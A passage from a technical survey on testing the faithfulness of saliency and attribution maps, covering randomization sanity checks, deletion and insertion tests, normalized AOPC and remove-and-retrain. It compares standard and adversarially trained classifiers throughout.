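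The team measured similarity in four ways. Two used Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, once with the signs of the scores and once without. For example, the maps (3, −2, 1) and (−3, 2, −1) have a rank correlation of −1 with signs and 1 without. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the means, variances and covariance of two maps within small windows. For the fourth, the team correlated the two maps' histograms of gradients (HOG), which record the directions in which a map's values change in each part of the image. All four measures were near zero when the team compared gradient maps with pure noise.

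| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| SmoothGrad | Map changes | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the object's outline stays | Signs change, but the object's outline stays |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but the map still marks most of the digit |

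On hand X-rays, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for a network trained to estimate a child's age from the bones and for a network with entirely random weights, so someone using the map to debug the trained network would learn almost nothing about that network.

### Why outlines survive in a random network

Adebayo and colleagues explained the resemblance to edge detectors with a very small network. It slides one 3×3 filter $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Away from the border, its input gradient is

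$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly coloured region, all the ReLUs are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some are active and some are not, and the gradient takes a different value. This happens whatever the filter weights are, so even an untrained convolutional network has something of an edge detector built in. Deeper networks may behave similarly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes the SmoothGrad map of a randomized network as a noisy edge detector, even though SmoothGrad passes the test.

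Gradient times input and integrated gradients keep the outline for another reason. They multiply gradients by the image, as Smilkov and colleagues had described, and this gives a recognisable picture even when the gradient is completely random. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) left the multiplication out of integrated gradients, and the SSIM between the maps of the trained and the randomized network fell by almost half. Once the top layer was random, rank correlation was near zero with or without the multiplication. Integrated gradients can therefore pass or fail the test depending on the similarity measure.

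### What a pass or a fail is worth

A faithful method must pass both tests, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method can pass them and still be uninformative. As an extreme example, a method that fills the map with random numbers, using the network's weights as the seed, would pass. The input gradient of the sine classifier from the previous section would also pass, because it depends on the classifier's weights, but it ranks about 940 useless inputs above the only useful one.

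Failing the weight test is also less conclusive than it looks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds the test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map of a trained network marks the digit. A random network also responds mainly to the digit, so the two maps can be similar even if the attribution method is perfectly sensitive to the model.

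They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of what a random network responds to. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to MNIST images and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In another, they placed two small ImageNet photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The trained networks' maps marked the relevant object, while the random networks' maps marked both. Guided backpropagation showed this difference as well as the input gradient did. The evidence is example maps rather than average scores. It refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but it gives no reason to trust the method on ordinary photographs, where its maps barely changed. Results on medical images also vary with the task. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness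 of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), guided backpropagation passed the cascading test on two sets of chest X-rays.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation does badly under weight randomization. But when they blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and recorded how far the class probability fell, it clearly beat the input gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. They trace the conflict partly to the similarity measure. For two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM in a small window is

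$$\frac{c + 2\, m_A m_B}{c + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \cdot \frac{d + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B)}{d + v_A + v_B}$$

where $m$ stands for a mean, $v$ for a variance and $\mathrm{cov}$ for the covariance, and $c$ and $d$ are small constants. Unrelated noise has zero covariance. The team proved that, as long as the covariance isn't negative, nothing gives a lower expected SSIM. A method can thus get the best possible score by producing noise, and the input gradients of standard networks look much like noise. A low SSIM may mean that the map depends on the weights or simply that the map was noisy to begin with.

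The cascading test also starts at the top and leaves the lower layers intact until late. If these layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no random layer above them can make the network respond to it, so a faithful map should give the grass a low score before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to keep their influence. A theorem in the paper compares two equally large groups of units, one with activations at least ten times those of the other. If the stronger group makes a positive contribution through random weights, the weaker group has at most about a 3 per cent chance of matching it. Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, which has them, the logits before and after randomizing a single layer were still clearly correlated. A faithful map should change only partly in these cases, and a method could score better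 only by becoming less faithful. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomization has any effect on a map, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Their smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before the comparison, and randomizes from the bottom layer up. Gradient-based methods looked less sensitive to the weights than before, and the largest SSIM gap between methods shrank slightly, from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Their efficient version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel at all. It computes

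$$\frac{H(\hat{e}) - H(e)}{H(e)}$$

where $e$ is the map of the trained network, $\hat{e}$ is the map of the fully random one, and $H$ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values. The idea is that a random network should give a more disordered map.

The efficient version ranked guided backpropagation above the input gradient, the reverse of the original finding. It also gave lower scores to a control that outputs pure noise, though the control didn't always come last. No attribution method did best on every dataset and network. Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests' own reliability from 0 to 1. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the new versions between 0.53 and 0.74, but the differences were often smaller than the spread between runs. All the methods passed the yes-or-no test, which fits Yona and Greenfeld's view that the requirement may be too weak to separate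 them. Current work still uses the cascading test in adjusted form. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports rank correlation and HOG similarity but omits SSIM because of Binder's results.

### Running the tests on robust models

There seems to be no published study of either randomization test on adversarially trained image classifiers. Comparisons of robust and standard models, such as the one by Bhusal and colleagues, measure other properties. A robust model's input gradient would almost certainly pass, because it is computed from the network's weights like any other gradient. It is harder to say whether it would pass more or less clearly than a standard model's gradient.

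Once all its weights are random, a robust network is no different from a standard network of the same architecture, so any difference between their scores must come from their maps before randomization. The robust model's gradient follows the outlines of objects, which makes it closer to the output of an edge detector, and a random convolutional network also tends to produce edges. The standard model's gradient looks like noise and is close to uncorrelated with anything.

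Suppose, for illustration, that a map's correlation with the edges in the image is 0.7 for the robust model, 0.1 for the standard model and 0.3 for the random network, and that the maps have nothing else in common. The robust map's correlation with the random network's map is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the standard map's is 0.03. The robust gradient looks less sensitive to the weights because its correlation is seven times higher, even though everything except the shared edges changed completely in both maps. A fairer test would subtract from each map whatever an edge detector's output can predict and correlate the remainders, which would make both correlations zero in this example.

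Two unrelated sparse maps can also have a high SSIM because both are nearly empty in the same places, and adversarial training makes maps sparser. Suppose two unrelated maps, scaled to run from −1 to 1, have similar means within a window. With the usual constants, their SSIM there is about 0.04 if both have a standard deviation of 0.2, but about 0.82 if both have a standard deviation of 0.02. The entropy-based version could err in the opposite direction. A sparse map starts with low entropy, which leaves more room for an increase than in a noisy map, so a robust model could score higher for reasons unrelated to the attribution method.

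A high baseline similarity can hide large changes in a map. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a medical image classifier, a smooth map without negative values kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original after full randomization. However, its ranking of image patches became negatively correlated with the original ranking, and the overlap between the top tenth of patches was close to chance.

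The chest X-ray study set a separate baseline for each attribution method, the average SSIM between 50 random pairs of that method's maps. One could also set a baseline for each model, but it would probably still be too strict for robust models, because maps of two different photographs don't share outlines, whereas the maps before and after randomization do. Comparisons between networks of different sizes have a similar problem. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes the weights in ten layers of each network, which is a larger share of a small network than of a large one.

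Label randomization would be difficult in practice for robust networks, because adversarial training on shuffled labels requires the network to memorise a wrong label for each image and for every slightly altered copy of it. A network might not reach 95 per cent training accuracy, and then the comparison would be with a model that had learned very little. The two-object tasks of Yona and Greenfeld look more promising. One could train a standard and a robust network on the same pairs of photographs and check whether each network's map leaves out the irrelevant photograph, since a map that merely followed edges would mark both.

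### Swapping a standard model for a robust one

The nearest direct evidence comes from swapping one trained network for another, rather than for a random one. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, used standard and robust versions of two ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. They either trained the robust versions against $\ell_2$ attacks with a budget of 3 or took them from earlier work. All comparisons used the same 1,735 images, which all four models classified correctly.

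The input gradients of the standard and the robust ResNet-50 had an average SSIM of 0.239. The two networks differ only in their weights, so the visible difference between their gradients shows that the gradient depends on what a network learned. Guided backpropagation on the standard network produced maps more similar to the robust network's plain gradient, with an SSIM of 0.377. SmoothGrad also increased the similarity, and more noisy samples increased it further, up to about 1.4 times the original value. A user who saw only these cleaner maps could easily think the standard network was similar to the robust one, although a tiny perturbation can fool the standard network.

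Bansal and colleagues regard this as a danger of cleaning up maps, and for guided backpropagation that seems right, since its maps depend so little on the weights. SmoothGrad is more complicated, because the average of the gradients over noisy images is exactly the gradient of the average score over those images. It therefore correctly describes the local behaviour of a smoothed version of the network. In the sine classifier, averaging over enough noisy images, with a noise standard deviation of 0.003, shrinks a typical gradient for one $z_i$ from 6.4 to about 0.07. Making the sine terms 100 times smaller instead shrinks it to 0.064. The two maps are nearly identical, but shifting every $z_i$ by 0.00016 in the worst direction still changes the original classifier's prediction, while the classifier with smaller sine terms keeps its prediction.

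Binder's objection to SSIM also applies here. Removing noise from a map raises its SSIM with any map that shares some of its structure, and the maps of two networks that both recognise a goblet may well share some. The rise from 0.239 to 0.377 therefore comes both from hiding a real difference between the networks and from removing noise that had hidden a real similarity. Multiplying by the image makes SSIM even harder to interpret. For one photograph in the supplement to *SAM*, the gradient-times-input maps of the standard and robust ResNet-50 already had an SSIM of 0.79, and using integrated gradients on the standard network raised it to 0.88.

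The team also added random noise to the images and compared each model's gradients before and after. Under rank correlation, the similarity was about 36 times higher for the robust models. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the average for the standard models must have been below 0.03, so the noise almost completely changed their ranking of pixels. SmoothGrad maps of robust models also depended less on the noise level and number of samples, with an average SSIM of 0.98 for the robust ResNet-50 and 0.79 for the standard one. However, maps made by sliding a grey patch over the image varied a lot with the size of the patch for both kinds of model. These results concern stability, which is separate from faithfulness. If a standard network's gradients change from one noisy copy of an image to the next, a faithful gradient map has to change with them.

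### Changing the gradient without changing the predictions

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point to a gap that no randomization test would reveal. Take any function $g$ of the image and add it to every logit, so that $\tilde{S}_k(x) = S_k(x) + g(x)$. The probabilities become

$$\tilde{p}_k = \frac{e^{S_k + g}}{\sum_j e^{S_j + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{S_k}}{e^{g} \sum_j e^{S_j}} = p_k$$

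and nothing about the predictions has changed. But the gradient of the logit is now $\nabla S_k + \nabla g$, and $g$ can be anything.

Suppose a classifier has two inputs and the logits $S_1 = 2x_1$ and $S_2 = 0$. Its gradient for class 1 is (2, 0). Adding $50x_2$ to both logits changes the gradient to (2, 50). The map then shows $x_2$ as by far the most important input, although $x_2$ has no effect on any probability. This map would still pass weight randomization, because 50 is one of the model's weights.

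Adversarial robustness does not guarantee a clean logit gradient. The usual adversarial training loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so shifting all logits by the same function of the input leaves the loss unchanged on every image, perturbed or not. For any robust model, there is therefore an equally robust one with the same predictions and an arbitrary logit gradient.

The argument doesn't show that trained networks contain a misleading shift of this kind. Nor can such a shift explain why the maps of robust models look better in general, because Tsipras and colleagues saw the same contrast in gradients of the loss. With the loss $\ell_k = -\log p_k$, we get

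$$\nabla \ell_k = -\nabla S_k + \sum_j p_j \nabla S_j, \qquad \nabla p_k = -p_k \nabla \ell_k$$

Adding $\nabla g$ to every $\nabla S_j$ leaves the loss gradient unchanged, because the probabilities add up to 1. The gradient of the probability is also unchanged, and it ranks the pixels identically because it is the loss gradient times a single number for the whole image. The gradient of the difference between two logits, which Etmann and colleagues used to analyze the distance to the boundary, is unchanged too.

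Srinivas and Fleuret then asked why logit gradients have any structure when they could be arbitrary. One can read a logit as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density, so its gradient is the direction that makes the image more typical of the class, according to the model. They suggest that gradients look meaningful when this implicit density is close to the real distribution of images. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, they trained a ResNet-18 to bring the two distributions closer, and its gradients looked clearer. Training that pushed the distributions apart made the gradients noisier.

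A penalty on the size of the logit gradient, which resembles the penalty implicit in adversarial training, also gave clear gradients. When the team generated images by following the gradients, a separate classifier recognised the intended class in 80 per cent of images from the penalised network and 59 per cent from the ordinary one. They conjecture that adversarial training works similarly, but they didn't test this. If they are right, a clean logit gradient partly reflects what the model has learned about how a typical dog looks, which may include pixels that don't help it tell dogs from cats.

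Loss gradients still have the weakness that the sine classifier illustrates. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a small, very rapid sine wave to the loss hardly changes the loss but can change its gradient enormously. In principle, this can happen in a robust model too, because a wave with a total height of 0.001 raises the worst-case loss by at most 0.001, however steep it is.

They also note that loss gradients are close to zero when the model is very confident, so small irregularities left over from training can dominate them. This could affect comparisons of standard and robust models, since the standard ResNet-50 that Nourelahi and colleagues tested was much more confident than the robust one. A standard model's confidence may cause some of the noise in its loss gradient, but probably not most of it, because its logit gradients are noisy too.

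## Tests that change the input and keep the model fixed

These tests change the image and keep the model fixed, unlike randomization tests, which scramble the model. If an attribution map assigns its highest values to a dog's head, covering the head should lower the model's "dog" score more than covering the grass does.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the two best-known tests of this kind in *RISE*, along with the attribution method of that name. They wanted tests that need no human annotation. A classifier may recognise a car partly by the road under it, and a correct map would then score badly against a human-drawn box around the car.

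Both tests rank the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest. Deletion replaces them in that order, usually with a constant colour, and tracks the probability $p_c$ of the predicted class. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred canvas and adds the pixels in the same order. The scores are the areas under the two curves:

$$D = \int_0^1 p_c(x_{-t})\,dt, \qquad I = \int_0^1 p_c(x_{+t})\,dt$$

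Here $x_{-t}$ is the image without its top-ranked fraction $t$ of pixels, and $x_{+t}$ contains only that fraction. A good map should have a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

Suppose a map of a dog photograph ranks four equal patches in the order head, body, grass, sky, and the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.90. One run of each test might look like this, with straight lines joining the points:

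| Patches removed or added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.293 |
| Insertion | 0 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.585 |

A map with the reverse ranking would get a deletion area of 0.585 and an insertion area of 0.293, because deleting the sky leaves the same picture as inserting the other three patches.

That symmetry holds only if both tests use the same filler. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion because a network can often guess what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings. For insertion, they preferred a blurred canvas because an oval group of pixels on a plain one might look like a balloon.

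### Images with holes in them

The balloon is an example of a general problem. Classifiers rarely train on photographs with missing pieces, so removing a piece may change the prediction for reasons unrelated to what was removed. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a flatworm photograph. A standard ResNet-50 then predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on the pattern of the holes. Across many images, once a quarter of the picture was black, the network's predictions were mostly unrelated to its content.

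This can make a removal test useless. Jain's team removed the patches ranked highest by each of four LIME maps: the network's own, one from a second network with the same architecture, one from a different architecture, and a random one. On the ResNet-50, removing the patches changed the prediction at about the same rate for all four maps, so the test couldn't distinguish the network's own explanation from a random one. Training on images with missing patches greatly reduced the problem, and tests that retrain the model are based on the same idea.

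The choice of filler also affects which attribution method scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested over 15 methods on a standard ResNet-50 and found that the deletion ranking changed greatly with the filler. They proved that this happens even for a linear score $w \cdot x$. Replacing pixel $i$ with zero changes the score by $w_i x_i$, so gradient times input does best. Adding random noise to the pixel changes the score by $w_i$ times the noise, so the plain gradient does best. Both maps describe the linear model correctly, but gradient times input measures each pixel's contribution to the score, while the gradient measures the score's sensitivity to changes in each pixel.

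Insertion rankings were more stable, but the reason is worrying. The test starts with an image that looks nothing like a photograph, and about 80 per cent of the area under the insertion curve came from images still far from the training data. Picard's team suspect that insertion mainly measures how quickly a ranking brings the image closer to that data. Most of the area under the deletion curve came from more familiar images.

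Adversarial training doesn't obviously prepare a network for the altered inputs these tests use. The usual $\ell_2$ budget on ImageNet is 3, but greying out 448 of an image's 50,176 pixels moves it by about 11 if each colour value in those pixels changes by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts an intervention as a valid test of faithfulness only if the model's training covered such inputs. Deletion with grey pixels fails this condition for both standard and robust image classifiers. If one classifier handles greyed-out pixels better than the other, their deletion curves will differ for every attribution map, including a random one.

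### Robust networks win one test and lose the other

Nourelahi and colleagues ran the largest comparison of standard and robust networks on these tests. Their ten main networks are standard and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet-v2, all trained on ImageNet. They also included two ResNet-50s trained with AdvProp, which uses a mix of ordinary and adversarial images.

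They tested nine attribution methods in three families:

- **Gradient-based:** the input gradient, integrated gradients, and SHAP, which estimates a pixel's average effect over many combinations of other pixels.
- **Activation-based:** GradCAM and its predecessor CAM, which works on only three of the five architectures.
- **Perturbation-based:** RISE, LIME, and two methods that search for a mask with a large effect on the score (meaningful perturbation and extremal perturbation).

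For each architecture, the tests used 2,000 images that both the standard and the robust network classified correctly. The tests excluded images with several marked objects or one very large object, and filled removed pixels with grey.

The robust network had the smaller deletion area for every method on every architecture, and the standard network always had the larger insertion area. Robust networks therefore looked more explainable on the deletion test and less explainable on the insertion test. The study also used human-drawn boxes, on which robust networks did better only with gradient-based methods.

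The scores for ResNet-50 show the pattern:

| Training | Mean confidence | Deletion, input gradient | Deletion, RISE | Insertion, input gradient | Insertion, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.89 | 0.125 | 0.108 | 0.585 | 0.819 |
| Adversarial | 0.56 | 0.078 | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.469 |
| AdvProp, 1 attack step | 0.91 | 0.120 | 0.112 | 0.699 | 0.839 |
| AdvProp, 5 attack steps | 0.90 | 0.140 | 0.117 | 0.733 | 0.847 |

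Nourelahi's team attribute the contradiction to differences in the models' confidence. A curve that starts at 0.56 tends to have less area under it than one that starts at 0.89, which improves the deletion score and worsens the insertion score. Across the networks, mean confidence had a rank correlation of 0.88 with mean deletion area, and across individual images the correlation was 0.78. For one photo of a pay phone, the CAM maps of the standard and robust GoogLeNet looked much the same, yet the robust network scored better on deletion and the standard one scored better on insertion. The team advise against using either test on models with different confidence levels.

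### Dividing by the starting score

A second model could give "dog" a probability of 0.50 for the same dog photograph. Its map would rank the patches in the same order as the first model's, and each removal or addition would change its score by the same proportion.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the intact image | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Deletion area | 0.293 | 0.163 |
| Insertion area | 0.585 | 0.325 |
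| Deletion area ÷ starting probability | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Insertion area ÷ starting probability | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The raw areas under the curves reproduce the contradiction. The less confident model scores better on deletion and worse on insertion, although the maps are equally good. Dividing the areas by the starting probability removes the difference.

One can do the same with Nourelahi's published averages, but only approximately, because a ratio of averages isn't the average of the ratios. With all methods pooled, the robust network then leads on insertion for all five architectures and on deletion for four. But the insertion results vary by method. With the input gradient, the robust network leads on all five architectures, scoring 0.89 on ResNet-50 against 0.66 for the standard network. With GradCAM and RISE, the standard network stays ahead on four of the five. On deletion, the robust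 ResNet-50 loses its lead with the input gradient, as both networks score 0.14.

Dividing by the starting score only partly corrects the problem, because probability isn't linear in the logits. In a two-class model, the probability is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the difference between the logits. Suppose $m$ is 6 and removing a patch halves it. The probability falls from 0.998 to 0.953, a relative drop of 4.5 per cent. Dividing both logits by 4 changes neither the predictions nor the ranking of pixels, but the same removal then takes $m$ from 1.5 to 0.75 and the probability from 0.818 to 0.679, a relative drop of 17 per cent. A less confident model therefore still has an advantage on deletion and a disadvantage on insertion.

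The input gradient's result on insertion is more interesting for this reason, since the robust networks lead there despite the remaining disadvantage. The AdvProp networks are as confident as the standard ResNet-50, so their areas can be compared with its areas without any division, and they also do better on insertion. Their insertion areas are larger by 0.09 to 0.15 for the gradient-based methods, but only by 0.01 to 0.05 for the others. Their deletion areas are about the same as the standard network's or slightly worse.

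Adversarial training may still have raised the insertion score without making the maps more faithful. The top pixels of a noisy gradient are scattered across the image, so the inputs in an insertion test are grey canvases with coloured specks. Adversarial training may make a network better at recognising objects in such images. The study has no random ranking for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from this better recognition.

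The problem with probabilities is easier to fix, by using the log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, instead. In the two-class example the log-odds equal $m$, so the removal halves them in both versions of the model. Unlike a raw logit, they also stay the same when the same function is added to every logit. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), an audit of text classifiers, reports how removing words changes both the probabilities and the log-odds.

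### When two perfect maps get different scores

Deletion scores may not be comparable even between two models with the same starting score. In the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the standard classifier adds up many weak features and the robust one uses a single strong feature. Suppose 99 weak features contribute equally and both classifiers start with a score of 1. Deleting features in the correct order lowers the standard classifier's score linearly, so the area under its curve is about 0.5. The robust classifier's score drops to zero after the first deletion, so its area is 0.005. Both attribution maps are perfectly faithful, but the robust classifier gets a far better deletion score because it relies on fewer features. Adversarial training makes gradients sparser, so this could bias real comparisons too.

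Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Normalized AOPC*. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average drop in the score as one removes features in a given order. Their example has two linear models, four inputs that all equal 1, and a starting score of 1 for both models:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

Removing the inputs of $f_1$ from most to least important lowers its score by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1, an average of 0.75. For $f_2$ the average is 0.90. No other ranking could produce a higher average on either model.

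Deletion and insertion can also disagree because of how a model combines its evidence, even when nothing is wrong with the maps or the masked images. If a photograph shows two dogs and the model needs only one of them, removing one dog changes nothing and inserting one restores the full score, so even the best map does poorly on deletion and well on insertion. For a model that needs both dogs, the reverse is true. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three common criteria, including close relatives of deletion and insertion, can rank the same two explanations of one prediction in opposite orders. They argue that whoever picks a criterion has to justify it by what the explanation is for.

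Edin's remedy is to place each score between the worst and best values that any ranking could reach on that model and image:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

The correct maps of $f_1$ and $f_2$ then both score 1. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order, so for longer inputs the team use a beam search, which extends only the few most promising orders at each step.

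Edin's team tested this on text classifiers built from four transformer architectures. For short restaurant and business reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first model but rather poor for the second. Normalizing hardly changed the ranking of attribution methods within a model, but it often changed the ranking of models. On a set of news articles, the model rankings before and after normalization had a correlation of only 0.25. The team also found eleven studies at leading venues that compare raw scores across models, some to show that a training method makes models more explainable.

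No published study seems to have used this normalization on standard and adversarially trained image classifiers. It would be impractical with single pixels, because a beam search that keeps five orders needs more than 12 billion model evaluations for one ImageNet photograph. With a grid of 7 × 7 patches, it would need about 12,000 for each limit, which is feasible for a few hundred images. The normalization still wouldn't solve the problem of unfamiliar images, because the best possible order might be the one that makes a photograph look least natural.

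### Using a correlation instead of an area

Another way to avoid differences in scale is to ask how well a map predicts the effects of removing pixels. The μFidelity score hides many random groups of pixels $T$ and computes

$$\mathrm{corr}_T\Big(\sum_{i \in T} a_i,\; S(x) - S(x_{-T})\Big)$$

where $a_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. Multiplying a model's scores by a constant doesn't change the correlation.

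Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) used this test in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* to compare standard networks with networks whose output can't change by more than the distance the input moves. This constraint makes the networks robust without adversarial training. On ImageNet, the input gradient of a standard ResNet-50 scored 0.049 when the filler was zero and 0.004 when it was random noise, while that of the constrained version scored 0.147 and 0.240. The constrained networks' gradients also did better on clothing images, faces, and cats and dogs. But GradCAM scored slightly higher on the standard network on ImageNet.

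This is some of the best evidence that plain gradients are more faithful in robust models, because differences in confidence can't explain it. A smoother function is closer to linear, and a linear function's gradient determines how its output responds to any change in the input. But even a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the effects of removal. Part of the difference may also come from the standard network's erratic reactions to masked images, which would lower the correlation for any map. The two kinds of network also used different activation functions and training losses, so robustness wasn't the only difference between them.

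### Adding the map to the image

Nielsen and colleagues ran deletion and insertion on small networks and found that the two tests gave contradictory results even for a single model. For a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, integrated gradients ranked first of six methods on deletion and last on insertion. GradCAM, which they computed at the first convolutional layer instead of the last, was the only method worse than random on deletion and the only one better than random on insertion. Differences in confidence between models can't explain a contradiction within one model, and the team attribute it to the replaced pixels.

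Their own test, EvalAttAI, removes nothing. It repeatedly adds a scaled-down copy of the attribution map $a$ to the image,

$$x_{s+1} = x_s + \varepsilon a, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1$$

and records how fast accuracy falls. A faithful map should change the important pixels most and therefore cause a steep fall. As a control, the team add random noise instead of a map, and they divide each accuracy curve by the one for noise.

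The study compared three networks: a standard ResNet-18, a ResNet-18 trained on images with added Gaussian noise at about a third of the image's power, and a Bayesian network that carries a mean and a covariance through every layer. Their accuracies on CIFAR-10 were 84, 70 and 68 per cent, respectively. The other three datasets contained small medical images of colon tissue, skin lesions and blood cells.

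Only the input gradient and SmoothGrad consistently did better than noise. No network was more explainable than the others across methods and datasets, although the Bayesian network did best with the input gradient. The team conclude that robust networks may not be more explainable in general, even though their attribution maps look more plausible.

The trouble with EvalAttAI is that adding a gradient to an image is very nearly an adversarial attack. No other small step of the same length changes the score as much. The input gradient should therefore come out near the top for almost any model, which makes its success here unsurprising. (The sign matters too. Adding the gradient of the correct class's score should raise that score, so one would expect a fall in accuracy only from a loss gradient or a map without signs.)

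Comparing models this way is even more problematic, because robust training is designed to make the score less steep. In the sine classifier from earlier, a shift of about 0.0045 against the gradient flips the prediction. After the sine terms shrink, the shift has to be about 2.4, or roughly 500 times as long. EvalAttAI would therefore rate the first map much better, even though that map hides the only useful input. Comparing with random noise doesn't help, because a short random shift barely affects either classifier. Dividing each shift's length by the distance to the model's nearest decision boundary gives about 1 for the original classifier and 2.7 for the modified one. This would remove most of the difference in steepness, but the test would still only measure how well the map points to the boundary.

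It is unclear how much this affects Nielsen's results. The study's robust ResNet-18 was trained to resist random noise, which protects less against worst-case changes than adversarial training does. An adversarially trained network would probably look worse on EvalAttAI, however good its maps were. The study is therefore weak evidence about adversarial training in either direction. It is better evidence that a more plausible map isn't necessarily a better guide to small changes, since the noise-trained network had no general advantage on EvalAttAI.

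### Vision transformers and text classifiers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a token, a vector that the network processes together with the others. Removing a patch only requires leaving out its token, with no filler. When Jain's team did this with a small transformer, the model usually kept its prediction or switched to a related class. The removal test also now distinguished between attribution maps. Predictions changed fastest when the team removed the patches ranked highest by the transformer's own LIME map, followed by those ranked highest by the map from a second transformer of the same design. Using the random map or the ResNet's map had little effect.

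This would be a good setting for comparing standard and adversarially trained models, but no published comparison seems to use it. The closest transformer studies use a different training method or remove pixels differently. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trained transformers to keep their attributions stable when the image is geometrically transformed. For ViT-B/16, the insertion area rose from 0.450 to 0.684 and the deletion area fell from 0.136 to 0.052. A change in confidence alone would tend to move both areas in the same direction, so something else must have improved, perhaps the attribution maps or the way the model handles partial images.

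*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports that a small transformer had less than half the deletion area of two families of convolutional networks. This raw comparison can easily mislead because the paper explained the transformer with a method that traces attention through the layers, so the difference could come from the network, the attribution method or the model's confidence.

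*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) tested adversarial training directly, though on text. It trained the language models BERT and RoBERTa on sentences in which an attack had replaced words with near-synonyms. It then used LIME to explain 1,000 test examples per dataset and measured the average drop in confidence as up to ten top-ranked words were removed. With adversarial training, BERT's score rose from 7.78 to 10.74 on long film reviews, from 33.43 to 34.25 on short ones, and from 12.78 to 13.18 on Yelp reviews. RoBERTa's scores also improved on all three datasets but stayed near or below zero.

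These are raw AOPC scores, so Edin's objection applies. A second form of adversarial training, in which a language model proposed the replacement words, raised BERT's score on the long film reviews but lowered it on the other two datasets. When ordinary paraphrases, made by translating sentences into German and back, were added to the training data, BERT's score on the short reviews fell from 33.43 to 0.39 while its accuracy hardly changed. Since ordinary paraphrases can change the score that much, we can conclude very little from adversarial training's gain of less than one point on the same reviews.

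## Remove-and-retrain tests

Masked images differ from the images a classifier was trained on, so remove-and-retrain tests train a new network on them. The score then doesn't depend directly on the original model's confidence, which should make standard and robust models easier to compare. Robust models do clearly better on most of these tests, but it is less clear whether this has much to do with faithfulness.

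### How ROAR works

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the original test, ROAR, which is short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Train a network on the original images and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked fraction $t$ of the pixels with the average colour.
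3. Train a new network with the same architecture, from scratch, on the altered training images.
4. Measure the new network's accuracy on the altered test images.

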